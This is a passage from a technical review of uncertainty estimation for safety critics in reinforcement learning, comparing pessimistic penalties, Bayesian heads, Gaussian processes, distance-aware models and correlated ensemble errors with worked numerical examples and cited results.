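Temporal-difference targets can turn a small penalty into a large one, because each label includes the inflated estimate for the next state. If the algorithm adds a penalty p at every step, the total overestimate approaches p/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.1 percentage points grows to 10 percentage points, enough to raise the estimate for a completely safe action to a 10% limit. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that if the overestimate is large, no action may pass and the agent would stop. They therefore limit the search to 100 samples, but their formal safety guarantee no longer applies when the agent takes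 an action that failed the check.

Pessimistic errors also tend to last. If an action has a true risk of 1% but an estimated risk of 20%, an agent with a 10% limit never tries it and never collects the data that would correct the estimate. When the estimate is too optimistic, the agent tries the action and gets that data, but only by crashing. RACER's rising speed limit is a compromise, because data from one speed provide some evidence about slightly higher speeds.

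*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) describes how pessimism can also leave a policy with little guidance. The policy uses the slope of the estimated cost to learn which way to adjust its actions, and that slope is nearly flat if pessimism makes every action look about equally dangerous. In the paper's tests on the simulated CarGoal2 task, the slopes of a conservative critic had a mean squared error of 1.95, against 0.58 for a plain safety critic.

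### Confining pessimism to uncertain cases

Bethell and colleagues' answer is the Uncertain Safety Critic, which applies more pessimism where a single critic is uncertain. Let g be the gradient of the critic's output with respect to its weights, which describes how each weight affects the estimate for one action. The uncertainty score is

u = gᵀ (Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + δI)⁻¹ g

where the sum runs over a batch of recorded steps and δ is now a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The score is high if the estimate depends on weights that the batch hardly constrains.

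For a linear model, the gradient is the list of input features, and u has the same form as the posterior variance in the earlier ice example. With four training steps on dry floors and δ = 1, u is 0.2 for a dry floor and 1.2 for an icy one. The critic weights its pessimism by log(1 + u), which is 0.18 for the dry floor and 0.79 for the icy one, and doubles the weight if the estimated cost is above the batch average. An uncertain action whose cost is wrongly estimated as below average therefore receives only half the weight of an equally uncertain action with an above-average estimate.

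In the published formula, the added term lowers the estimated cost of random actions and raises that of the recorded action, the reverse of Bharadhwaj and colleagues' objective. Unless this is a misprint, the critic is pessimistic about uncertain actions in the data rather than about actions missing from them.

A refinement step then selects the most uncertain recorded actions and gives them artificial cost labels, interpolated from similar actions for which the critic's uncertainty is low. These labels can reduce the critic's uncertainty without adding any evidence, and they rely on the assumption that similar situations carry similar risks. If the nearest low-uncertainty examples to an icy floor are dry floors, the ice will be labelled safe.

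Bethell and colleagues compared the method with plain and conservative safety critics, and with DDPG, which has no safety critic. They tested each on four car-navigation tasks with hazards, a robot arm and a simulated runner with a speed limit. The table shows average cost per episode, with reward in brackets.

| Task | DDPG | Plain critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
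| CarGoal1 | 1.05 (6.57) | 1.02 (6.60) | 1.03 (6.56) | 0.96 (6.55) |
| CarGoal2 | 5.36 (8.74) | 5.65 (7.54) | 5.28 (8.65) | 5.05 (8.84) |
| CarButton1 | 9.50 (6.20) | 5.96 (5.12) | 5.57 (5.48) | 6.01 (6.38) |
| CarButton2 | 10.30 (7.51) | 4.04 (2.48) | 6.49 (6.45) | 6.32 (7.69) |
| FetchReach | 8.19 (−4.36) | 3.18 (1.98) | 3.91 (−1.53) | 3.20 (3.92) |
| HalfCheetah | 21.82 (5.71) | 0.32 (3.19) | 2.71 (4.13) | 0.20 (3.76) |

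The paper claims about 40% fewer safety violations and an 83% lower error in the cost gradient. Its example for the 40% is CarButton1, where cost was 37% lower than with DDPG, which has no safety mechanism. The other two safety critics had slightly lower costs on that task than the uncertain one. The 83% matches the result on CarGoal2, where the gradient error was 0.58 with the plain critic and 0.10 with the uncertain one.

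The table supports a more modest claim, that the uncertain critic usually earned more reward than the other safety critics at a similar cost. Many of the differences are small compared with the spread of the results, which was about 2 cost units in both CarButton tasks. The conservative critic had a higher cost than the plain one on four of the six tasks, which fits the argument that blanket pessimism can make learning worse. But no experiment replaced the uncertainty score with a constant, so it is unclear how much the score contributed.

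### Judging the whole policy

Pessimism can also be excessive when a rule combines estimates from different critics into a set that no single critic predicts. Suppose one critic gives braking a 40% risk and swerving a 10% risk, and another gives the reverse. Taking the highest estimate for each action gives both actions a 40% risk. A policy that brakes half the time and swerves the other half then appears to have a 40% risk, although both critics put it at 25%.

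*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) addresses this with Epistemic Robust SAC, an extension of SAC-N. SAC-N learns from a fixed dataset and uses the lowest reward estimate among N critics for each action. Epistemic Robust SAC replaces these separate bounds with a set of plausible estimates for all the actions together, and evaluates the policy using the worst member of that set. In one version, the set contains every weighted average of the critics' predictions, which gives 25% in the example.

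Another version uses an ellipsoid fitted to the predictions. For a policy with action probabilities π, mean estimates μ and covariance Σ, its worst-case reward is

πᵀμ − r · √(πᵀΣπ)

where r is the radius of the ellipsoid. This is the familiar rule of k standard deviations, applied to the whole policy instead of a single action.

In a simulated moon-landing task with only 1,000 recorded steps, the ellipsoid version scored 97 and SAC-N scored 69. A reference policy scores 100 on this scale. With 100,000 steps, the scores were 104 and 98. The gain was larger with less data, as expected if the method handles epistemic uncertainty better.

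The experiments measured reward and had no separate safety cost, so they don't show that the method prevents failures. Weighted averages also lose their advantage for a policy that always takes the same action, because the worst case is then the same as with separate bounds. A safety filter that checks one proposed action at a time would therefore gain nothing from them.

In Chenreddy and Delage's small test tasks, an ellipsoid covering 90% of the critics' predictions gave better results than one covering all of them, probably because it excludes outliers. In RACER's simulated rollover, however, the outlier was the only critic that predicted the danger.

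### Why the penalty still needs good uncertainty

Limiting pessimism to uncertain cases answers the objection only if the uncertainty estimate is higher for dangerous unfamiliar actions than for safe familiar ones. Suppose the risk limit is 10%. The ensemble correctly estimates the risk of a familiar action at 4%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point across its members. It estimates the risk of an unfamiliar action at 2%, but the true risk is 60%.

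The same penalty can't work for both actions, because it would have to exceed 8 points to block the unfamiliar action and stay below 6 to allow the familiar one. If the critics' estimates have a standard deviation of 4 points for the unfamiliar action and half a point for the familiar one, adding k standard deviations gives the right result for any k between 2 and 12. This wide range helps because the engineer doesn't have to know exactly how large the danger is. But if the standard deviation is half a point for both actions, k would have to be above 16 to block the unfamiliar action and below 12 to allow the familiar one, so no value works.

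Lütjens and colleagues' uncooperative pedestrians may be a case of this kind. If every critic estimates a risk of about 1%, the highest estimate is also about 1%, and adding a multiple of the near-zero spread will barely raise it. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method doesn't rely on disagreement, but it would probably fail here too. An agent that walks past these pedestrians is repeating an action common in its data, so π/β is close to 1 and the method adds almost nothing to the estimated risk.

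## Bayesian heads and distance-aware models

An ensemble fails to flag an unfamiliar input if its networks happen to agree on it, and distance-aware models are meant to avoid this failure. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) call a model distance aware if some measure of its uncertainty, such as its variance, increases with the input's distance from the training data.

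Ordinary classifiers are not distance-aware. Their confidence depends on distance from the decision boundary, where both answers are equally likely, and an input far from all the training data can also be far from the boundary. In Liu and colleagues' two-dimensional tests, deep ensembles and MC dropout gave uncertain predictions near the boundary but confident ones for a distant cluster of unfamiliar points.

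### The variance of a Bayesian head

A Bayesian head treats everything before the output layer as fixed. This fixed part, the encoder, turns an input into a list of features φ, and the prediction is the weighted sum φᵀw. The posterior covariance of the weights has the same form as in the earlier ice example. With prior variance λ, noise variance σ² and the training examples' features as the rows of a matrix Φ, it is

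C = (ΦᵀΦ/σ² + I/λ)⁻¹

If w̄ is the posterior mean, the variance of a new prediction is

E[(φᵀw − φᵀw̄)²] = φᵀ E[(w − w̄)(w − w̄)ᵀ] φ = φᵀCφ

If λ and σ² are both 1 and all 100 training examples have the features (1, 0), then C is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/101 and 1.

| Features of the new input | Variance |
|---|---|
| (1, 0), as in training | 0.01 |
| (0.71, 0.71), halfway | 0.50 |
| (0, 1), at right angles | 1 |

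Each example reduces the variance only along the direction of its feature vector. The variance keeps its prior value in directions orthogonal to the data, however many examples like the existing ones the engineer adds.

The formula for C does not include the labels, so the variance for (1, 0) is 0.01 whether the 100 examples all ended safely, all ended in crashes or were evenly split. A Bayesian head would therefore probably also have missed the pedestrians in Lütjens and colleagues' study who looked familiar but did not cooperate.

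A linear head can also miss a new combination of familiar features. Suppose the first feature indicates a wet road and the second a sharp bend, and the data contain 100 examples of each but none of both together. The variance for a wet bend, (1, 1), is then only 0.02.

A critic that predicts failure or no failure needs an approximation, because its exact posterior isn't Gaussian. A last-layer Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with a spread that matches the curvature of the training loss there. Each example now adds p(1 − p)·φφᵀ to the inverse of C, where p is the predicted probability of failure. With p = 0.5, 100 examples reduce the variance of the logit from 1 to 0.04. With p = 0.01, they reduce it only to 0.50, because 100 mostly uneventful trials are weak evidence about whether a risk is 0.5% or 2%. Reducing the variance to 0.01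 then takes 10,000 examples.

### Gaussian processes and early safe learning

A Gaussian process (GP) can flag the wet bend because it compares whole inputs instead of directions. Its kernel k specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs are related. The usual choice for distance awareness is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel

k = exp(−d²/2l²)

where d is the distance between the inputs and l is the length-scale. If the prior and noise variances are 1 and all n observations are at one point, the variance at distance d from it is 1 − k²·n/(n + 1). For n = 100 and l = 1, this gives:

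| Distance from the data | Variance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.98 |

Even a million observations at the same point would leave a variance of 0.63 at distance 1. But the variance also depends on the length-scale, and with l = 5 it would be only 0.05 at that distance. The estimate also returns to its prior value far from the data. If the prior logit is 0, the critic gives a distant input a risk of about 50%, so a safety filter with a 10% limit blocks it without any added penalty.

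Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, used a GP to learn a system's dynamics without leaving the region from which it can recover. They define this region with a Lyapunov function v, a generalised energy that is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. If every step within a region bounded by one energy level reduces v, the system stays in that region and eventually reaches the target. The GP predicts the next state with uncertainty s, so the algorithm checks whether

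v(predicted next state) + L·β·s

is below the current value of v. L limits how steeply v can change, and β sets the width of the confidence interval. Suppose v is now 10, its predicted next value is 8, and L·β is 2. If s is 0.5, the upper bound is 9 and the action passes. If s is 1.5, the bound is 11 and the action fails, although the predicted next state is the same.

The system collects data only where actions pass, which reduces uncertainty nearby and lets the region grow. On a simulated pendulum, the algorithm improved a neural network policy without the pendulum ever falling.

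Berkenkamp and colleagues' guarantee requires an initial policy that is safe in some small region, and dynamics that don't change abruptly between neighbouring states. It also assumes that, with high probability, the true dynamics lie within the confidence interval at every state and action. It is disputed whether a safety critic's uncertainty estimates are that reliable. The algorithm also checks its stability condition on a grid of states, which becomes impractical in high dimensions.

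### Distance between learned features

The computing time of an exact GP grows with the cube of the number of training examples, and distances between raw images are often meaningless. Deep kernel learning addresses both problems by applying the kernel to a network's features and summarising the data with a small set of learned reference points, called inducing points. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version called DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation). Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and DUE ran only 3% slower than an ordinary network.

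Liu and colleagues' method, SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), turns the GP back into a Bayesian head. It passes the encoder's features through 1,024 cosine functions with fixed random weights. The inner product of the resulting feature vectors is close to the RBF kernel, so two inputs that the encoder places far apart have vectors almost at right angles. An input far from all the training data therefore has a variance close to 1. SNGP computes C with the Laplace formula in one pass through the training data. It took 6.25 milliseconds per image to make predictions, compared with 38.10 for an ensemble of ten networks.

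Liu and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and used house-number images from SVHN as OOD inputs. SNGP scored 0.990 and the ensemble 0.964 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how many alarms are correct as the threshold changes. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) used the same datasets but measured AUROC and used a different uncertainty score. Their ensemble of five scored 0.967, ahead of DUE at 0.958 and SNGP at 0.940, so the ranking seems to depend on how the test is set up. Both tests measured the detection of OOD inputs rather than hazards.

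Posterior networks estimate how much nearby data there is. A density model measures how common an input's features were in training, and a multiple of that density serves as a count n of nearby examples. The final estimate is a weighted average

(prior estimate + n · network's estimate) / (1 + n)

where the prior counts as one example. Suppose the prior risk is 50% and the network's estimate is 2%. The result is 2.5% for n = 100, 26% for n = 1 and 49.5% for n = 0.01. Charpentier and colleagues applied the same rule to reward estimates in a Q-network, where posterior networks and deep kernels detected pure noise better than dropout or ensembles did.

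### Feature collapse

These methods measure distance or density on the encoder's features, not on the raw input. Suppose a robot has passed through 100 open doorways and now approaches a closed glass door. If the encoder gives the door the same features as a doorway, the head returns a low variance, such as 0.01. Adjusting the prior or the length-scale can't fix this. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call this failure feature collapse.

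The encoder can easily lose such a difference. If every opening in the training data was passable, reflections on glass never helped predict a collision, so training did not require the encoder to preserve them.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues also prove that the training objective for deep kernels encourages collapse. The objective includes a complexity penalty, the log determinant of the kernel matrix plus noise. For two training inputs with a noise variance of 0.01 and a kernel value of k between them, the determinant is 1.01² − k². If the encoder moves their features closer together and k rises from 0 to 0.99, the penalty falls from 0.02 to −3.2. Once the model fits the data as well as it can, the only way left to reduce the loss is to merge features. In a two-dimensional example, an unconstrained encoder squeezed the whole plane onto a line and moved a point from an empty area into the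 middle of a training class.

In a CIFAR-10 and SVHN test, one deep kernel method had an AUROC of 0.498 with an unconstrained encoder, no better than guessing, and 0.959 with an encoder constrained to preserve distances. But the two encoders also had different architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole gain. Liu and colleagues tested the constraint more cleanly by comparing the same GP network with and without it. Adding the constraint raised the score from 0.976 to 0.990 on house numbers and from 0.887 to 0.905 on photographs of unfamiliar objects.

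### Making the encoder preserve distances

The constraint requires the distance between two inputs' features to be between L₁ and L₂ times the distance between the inputs. The lower limit prevents the encoder from merging different inputs, and the upper limit prevents trivial input changes from having large effects on the features.

SNGP achieves this with residual blocks, which add a learned correction to their input. Spectral normalisation rescales the weights during training so that the correction changes by at most α times as much as the input. If α is below 1, the correction can't fully cancel a difference between two inputs. For a network with B blocks, L₁ = (1 − α)^B and L₂ = (1 + α)^B. With 11 blocks, this gives:

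| α | Smallest guaranteed multiple | Largest possible multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | 86 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹¹ | 1,165 |

With α = 0.5, the encoder can shrink a difference about 2,000-fold and still satisfy the constraint, which in practice is little better than collapse. Setting α to 0.1 gives a useful guarantee but leaves the network much less freedom to learn. Van Amersfoort and colleagues limited the size of each layer's weights to 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy, but a limit above 1 does not ensure the lower bound. They also acknowledge that layers that reduce an image's resolution break the constraint, and that their method can't guarantee correct uncertainty. The support for the constraint therefore comes more from experiments than from the proof.

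SNGP can also lose its distance awareness as data accumulate. With a finite number of random features, the feature vectors of distant inputs are only approximately at right angles, so each training example can slightly reduce the variance far away. Suppose half the training examples have features (1, 0.05) and half have (1, −0.05). The variance at a distant input with features (0, 1) is 0.80 after 100 examples but only 0.0004 after a million. Van Amersfoort and colleagues observed this effect in a region with no training data. SNGP was very uncertain there after 1,000 examples but as confident as on familiar inputs after a million, while DUE's uncertainty stayed about the same.

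Even an encoder that preserves distances perfectly would not solve the problem of the repainted walls. In a camera image of 16 by 16 pixels, new paint that changes the brightness of every pixel by 0.2 moves the image a distance of 3.2. A cable across the robot's path that changes eight pixels by 0.5 moves it only 1.4, so the critic would be more uncertain about the paint. Liu and colleagues expect the constraint to preserve meaningful similarity rather than pixel differences. A loose constraint lets training reduce the effect of paint, but it also permits an encoder that hides the cable.

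Liu and colleagues' theoretical argument has a similar limitation. They prove that if any outcome is possible outside the training data, giving every answer the same probability achieves the best worst-case score. A safety critic that followed this rule would assign a 50% risk to everything unfamiliar, including a harmless repainted wall. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a follow-up, recommends using both distance from the data and distance from the decision boundary. The critic's risk estimate could then reflect how clear the prediction is as well as how unfamiliar the input is, although the prediction may itself be wrong on new inputs.

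Gradual changes, such as fading light, are another difficulty. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that such methods detect OOD data well but become poorly calibrated as conditions shift. Liu and colleagues reported better results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the calibration error was 0.090 for SNGP and 0.087 for the ensemble.

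### Uncertainty in every weight

A fixed encoder can hide a hazard, and treating its weights as uncertain too does not necessarily solve the problem. A full Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over all its weights, but D'Angelo and Henning (2021) show in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that even exact inference need not make the network uncertain about unfamiliar inputs.

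They illustrate this with a model that contains only two hypotheses, which disagree about every input. For example, every floor might be slippery under one hypothesis and none under the other. After one firm step on concrete, the model becomes certain that no floor is slippery, not even ice, which is the correct inference given its prior.

Real networks can represent far more functions, but the prior over their weights still makes some functions more plausible than others before training. As its layers get wider, a Bayesian network approaches a GP whose kernel depends on the activation function, the nonlinear operation inside each unit. With an RBF kernel, the variance is roughly a constant minus the density of the training data, so it is higher where data are sparse, which makes it suitable for an alarm. The common ReLU (rectified linear unit) activation instead gives a kernel whose prior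 variance changes with the input, and D'Angelo and Henning found no clear link between this kernel and distance. On small problems, networks with cosine activations behaved similarly to a GP with an RBF kernel.

In a test with handwritten digits, a very wide ReLU network was much more uncertain about one ordinary digit than about a picture of clothing. D'Angelo and Henning chose the digit the network was most uncertain about and the out-of-distribution picture it was least uncertain about, so the example shows that this failure can happen but not how often.

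They also argue that good generalisation can conflict with detecting unfamiliar inputs. On data with a repeating pattern, a GP designed for such patterns had a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for a GP with an RBF kernel. But it also confidently extended the pattern beyond the data. This helps if the pattern continues there but is dangerous otherwise, and the training data cannot show which is the case.

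Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, measured the accuracy of full Bayesian neural networks when the inputs change. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that approximates the posterior closely. The Bayesian network was over 5 points more accurate than a conventionally trained network on ordinary photographs, but on heavily pixelated ones it was right only 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the conventional network.

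Their explanation involves directions in which the training data never vary. The corner pixels of handwritten digits are always black, so the weights attached to them do not affect the training predictions, and their posterior equals their prior. If noise brightens those pixels, the random weights disturb the prediction. Conventional training pushes these weights towards zero, so the noise has little effect on the prediction.

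The random weights would be useful for an alarm because they make predictions differ across posterior samples, but Izmailov and colleagues measured accuracy and did not test alarms. In a linear head, the random weights increase the variance of the prediction without changing its average. In a deep network, their effects pass through nonlinear layers and can also change the average.

Izmailov and colleagues improved accuracy with a prior that keeps the first layer's weights small in directions where the data never vary, but this could be harmful for an alarm. In the two-feature example, if the second weight's prior variance is reduced from 1 to 0.001, the variance at right angles to the data also falls to 0.001. The model is then less sensitive to irrelevant noise, but it would also be confident on inputs where a hazard appears only in the second feature.

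### Bayesian models in safe control since 2025

Recent work on safe control also uses Bayesian models with barrier functions. A barrier function is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and the controller must keep it from falling too quickly. *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (2025) requires this condition to hold for every model in a credible set, which contains the true model with a chosen posterior probability.

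Suppose a cart is 2 m from a wall, the barrier is that distance, and the rule allows the barrier to shrink by at most half its value per second. The cart may then approach at up to 1 m/s. If the models in the credible set predict speeds between 0.6 and 1.2 m/s for an action, the controller rejects the action, even if the most likely speed is 0.9 m/s. The guarantee depends on the posterior, so an unsuitable prior can still make it misleading.

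*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a method by Brunke and Zhou that learns the unknown part of the dynamics with Bayesian linear regression on hand-designed features. Because the method has no learned encoder, training cannot cause feature collapse, but the engineer has to anticipate which features will matter. The review also covers an approach that combines barrier conditions with a GP that estimates the value of actions directly, applied to a quadrotor and a small brush-driven robot.

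*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses an ensemble of dynamics models, which it combines with a learned barrier function. Feature collapse remains a concern for deep kernels, and *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) addresses it by constraining the encoder, as van Amersfoort and colleagues did.

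Bethell and colleagues' Uncertain Safety Critic, also from 2026, comes close to a Bayesian head inside a safety critic. Its uncertainty score is φᵀCφ with gradients in place of features. Using gradients could help with feature collapse, though Bethell and colleagues did not test this. Even if a glass door and an open doorway produce the same final features, the gradients for the earlier layers can still differ because the images differ.

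## Do ensemble members make the same mistakes?

How often the networks in an ensemble agree on a wrong answer depends on how much of each network's error the others share.

### How a shared error hides

In any unfamiliar situation, a critic's error has a part common to all the critics and a private part that differs between them. Suppose both parts average zero over many such situations and the private parts are independent. Let s be the variance of one critic's error and r the correlation between any two critics' errors (here s and r do not mean state and reward). The common part then has variance rs, and each private part has variance (1 − r)s.

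Disagreement depends only on differences between critics, and the common part cancels out of every difference. The expected variance across the ensemble is therefore

s(1 − r)

Averaging N critics divides the variance of the private parts by N but leaves the common part as it was, so the error variance of the mean is

s(r + (1 − r)/N)

With s = 1, r = 0.9 and N = 5, the typical spread is √0.1, or 0.32, and the typical error of the mean is √0.92, or 0.96. The table gives other values for s = 1. The last column shows how many spreads an engineer must add to the mean of five critics to get an upper bound that holds in 95% of cases, if the errors are Gaussian.

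| Correlation | Spread | Error, 5 critics | Error, 50 critics | Spreads to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 5.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 16 |

Adding more critics barely helps once their errors are highly correlated. If the correlation were the same everywhere, the engineer could compensate by adding a larger multiple of the spread to the critics' estimate, because the spread would still rise with the error.

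The problem is harder when the correlation rises in unfamiliar situations. Suppose s is 0.04 and r is 0.2 in familiar situations, while s is 1 and r is 0.97 in unfamiliar ones. The spread is then 0.18 in the familiar case and 0.17 in the unfamiliar one, but the error of the mean grows from 0.12 to 0.99. Any threshold on the spread that flags the unfamiliar case also flags the familiar one. In Shithil and Liu's USB experiments, the ensemble flagged fewer unsafe runs in altered conditions and also raised fewer false alarms. A rising correlation is one possible explanation.

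The critics' outputs aren't enough to determine the correlation either. A spread of 0.32 can come from s = 1 and r = 0.9, or from s = 0.1 and r = 0. The mean of five critics has a typical error of 0.96 in the first case and 0.14 in the second.

Using the highest estimate in the ensemble does not catch dangerous actions that every critic misses. Suppose each of five critics misses 10% of dangerous actions. If the misses are independent, all five critics miss the same action once in 100,000 cases. If instead every critic misses the same 2% of dangerous actions, and each independently misses about 8% of the rest, each critic's miss rate is still about 10%, but all five now miss 2%, which is 2,000 times as many. Increasing the ensemble to 50 critics would not reduce that 2%.

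### Where shared errors come from

If the training data contain no examples of a failure, none of the critics trained on them will see one, and resampling the data cannot add any. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) found a similar problem in *Why So Pessimistic?* with ensembles of critics that learn to predict reward from a fixed dataset. When the data came only from an expert, the ensemble's disagreement could be insufficient, and they had to add a separate penalty on actions missing from the data. They believe the networks cannot predict a sensible range of values for poor actions if the data contain none. A safety critic trained only on careful driving would have the same problem.

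If critics share an encoder, none of them can use information that the encoder discards. Ghasemipour and colleagues compared fully separate networks with a network that has one output head per member, and with two other designs that share most of their weights. On difficult maze tasks, all three weight-sharing designs failed for most settings, even with 64 members, whereas 64 separate networks did well. The multi-head network trained much faster, at 88% of the speed of a single network, compared with 11% for the separate networks. The comparison measured task scores, not correlation between members, so lost diversity is a likely but unproven explanation for the failures.

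The policy makes shared errors a bigger problem because it chooses which actions the critics judge. Suppose two actions are equally dangerous. All five critics estimate a 1% risk for the first action. For the second, four critics estimate 1% and one estimates 40%. A pessimistic rule blocks the second action and allows the first. The dangerous actions that the robot takes will therefore tend to be those on which the critics share an error, and the correlation between their errors will be higher on these actions than on random ones.

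### Shared and independent targets

As Osband and colleagues explained, a shared temporal-difference target can create agreement even between fully separate networks. Suppose three critics give an unfamiliar state risks of 10%, 30% and 50%, and a familiar state always leads to it. With a discount factor of 1, training has these effects on the familiar state:

| Target for each critic | Estimates after training | Spread | Mean plus one spread |
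|---|---|---|---|
| Its own estimate | 10%, 30%, 50% | 20 points | 50% |
| The shared mean | 30%, 30%, 30% | 0 | 30% |
| The shared mean plus one spread | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 | 50% |

The last two rows assume that the critics fit their shared target exactly. The shared pessimistic target gives the same cautious estimate as independent targets, but it removes the disagreement between critics. An alarm based on that disagreement would not go off until the robot reached the unfamiliar state.

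Pessimism and shared targets can also combine badly over many steps. Ghasemipour and colleagues analysed this for infinitely wide networks, whose predictions after training have an exact formula. For reward critics, a pessimistic estimate is the mean minus a penalty. Let d be a critic's random deviation at each recorded step and B the matrix that carries the effect of each deviation back to earlier states. The penalties are

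independent targets: √E[(Bd)²]

shared targets: B·√E[d²]

With independent targets, each critic's deviations add up along the path before the algorithm measures the spread across critics. With shared targets, the algorithm measures the spread at each step and then adds up the spreads. Suppose each of 20 steps contributes an independent deviation with a standard deviation of 2, and B gives every step a weight of 1. The penalty is then 2√20, or about 9, with independent targets and 40 with shared ones, because adding up the spreads doesn't account for independent deviations partly canceling out.

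In other cases, a shared target makes the critic too optimistic, because some entries of B can be negative when a network extrapolates. If a straight line passes through points at positions 0 and 1, raising the left point by 1 lowers the line at position 2 by 1. In the same way, lowering the value of one state can raise the value of another. Suppose B gives two steps weights of 1 and −0.5, and their independent deviations have standard deviations of 1 and 3. The shared penalty is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is a bonus. With independent targets, the penalty is √(1 + 2.25), or about 1.8, and it can never be negative because it is a standard deviation.

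In a safety critic, the same effect could lower the estimated risk of an action the critics are uncertain about. However, the proof assumes that episodes never end, whereas a safety critic's episodes end when a failure occurs.

Ghasemipour and colleagues checked the prediction on 1,000 small random problems with linear critics. After they excluded problems in which training would diverge, 221 of the rest, or at least 22%, had at least one state with a bonus instead of a penalty. The test shows that the failure is easy to produce, but each problem had only 25 recorded steps for inputs with 60 dimensions, so the test doesn't measure how common the failure is in practice.

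In another experiment, critics with independent targets disagreed before the agent reached an unfamiliar region. The agent moves right along a line from −1 to 1, and the data contain nothing between −0.33 and 0.33, so it has to cross this gap if it starts on the left but not if it starts on the right. The 64 critics disagreed widely on the left and in the gap but little on the right. Shared pessimistic targets also gave a reasonable lower bound on the value in this example, so they don't fail everywhere.

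The differences were larger on standard benchmarks. MSG (Model Standard-deviation Gradients), the team's algorithm with independent targets, scored 72.6 and 71.4 on two datasets from a large maze, using 64 networks. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 39.6 and 47.5. Versions of MSG with shared pessimistic targets failed to solve the maze tasks with either 4 or 64 networks, although their code differed from MSG's in only two lines. The team ran these versions only twice per setting, compared with five times for MSG, but a complete failure is hard to attribute to chance.

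On easier locomotion tasks, four critics trained on a shared mean minus one standard deviation did worse than a single critic. The paper is inconsistent about a version with a shared minimum. According to the main text, it did as well as MSG when both had four critics, but according to the appendix, it did much worse.

MSG's best maze results required a penalty of four or eight standard deviations. In the Gaussian calculation above, a 95% bound with 64 critics requires a penalty of four if their correlation is about 0.86, and eight if it is 0.96. Penalties this large fit the idea that the spread greatly understates the error. But the team chose the penalty to maximise the score and tried only these two values on the mazes, so the penalty is not a measurement of the correlation.

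Kanazawa, Wang and Gupta (2022), in *Distributional Actor-Critic Ensemble for Uncertainty-Aware Continuous Control*, deliberately use the shared mean in the second row of the table. Their critics come to agree about state-action pairs that occur often in the data, so any remaining disagreement indicates that a pair is new. This works well for deciding what to explore, because the critics disagree where data are missing. With independent targets, the critics also disagree about familiar states that lead to those new pairs. This earlier signal is better for a robot that needs time to stop.

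Shared pessimistic targets are still used. *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures* (Soffair and Katz, 2026) describes its critics as independently trained, but they all train on one target, which includes the lowest estimate minus a multiple of the standard deviation. On six simulated locomotion tasks, the best setting earned an average of 18.5% more reward than one standard algorithm and 18.8% more than another. A shared target can therefore improve learning, but higher reward does not show that the critics disagree more when their errors are larger.

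Chenreddy and Delage warn that training on a shared target can make all the predictions for a state-action pair collapse to a single value. They recommend measures such as stopping the training early or adding a prior. Without them, training removes the spread that the algorithm uses to set its penalty.

### Less disagreement in larger networks

Larger critics should make smaller errors, but they may also disagree less about the errors that remain. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts from a simple case in which each ensemble member is the average of M networks. Averaging reduces the errors that the networks don't share, so the expected variance between members falls to s(1 − r)/M, where s is the variance of each network's error and r is the correlation between networks' errors. With s = 1 and r = 0.9, the standard deviation between members is 0.32 for M = 1 and 0.09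 for M = 12. Averaging doesn't reduce the error that the networks share, so the average of all the networks still has a typical error of about 0.95.

Kirsch tested this with 24 networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, grouping them in arrangements that ranged from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. Larger groups disagreed less with one another about the house-number images of SVHN, and their disagreement was slightly worse at separating these images from CIFAR-10. Engineers wouldn't build a safety critic this way, but the result matters because Kirsch suspects that a single wide network behaves like such a group, with many internal parts whose errors average out before they reach the output.

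Kirsch tested wider networks on handwritten digits, training ten for each width. As the width increased, the networks disagreed less about both digits and pictures of clothing, while their accuracy on digits hardly changed. However, their disagreement distinguished the two kinds of image slightly better. An engineer who moved to a wider network would get fewer warnings with the old alarm threshold, but after adjusting the threshold, the alarm would work at least as well as before. Kirsch adds that an earlier study of similar networks trained on CIFAR-10 did find a significant decline in detection.

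Kirsch then extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network to look for the hidden ensemble. The selection favoured networks that fitted the digits but used different parts of the original. The extracted networks recovered much of the disagreement among ten separately trained networks. This fits his explanation but, as he acknowledges, doesn't prove it, because a procedure that selects for difference is likely to find some.

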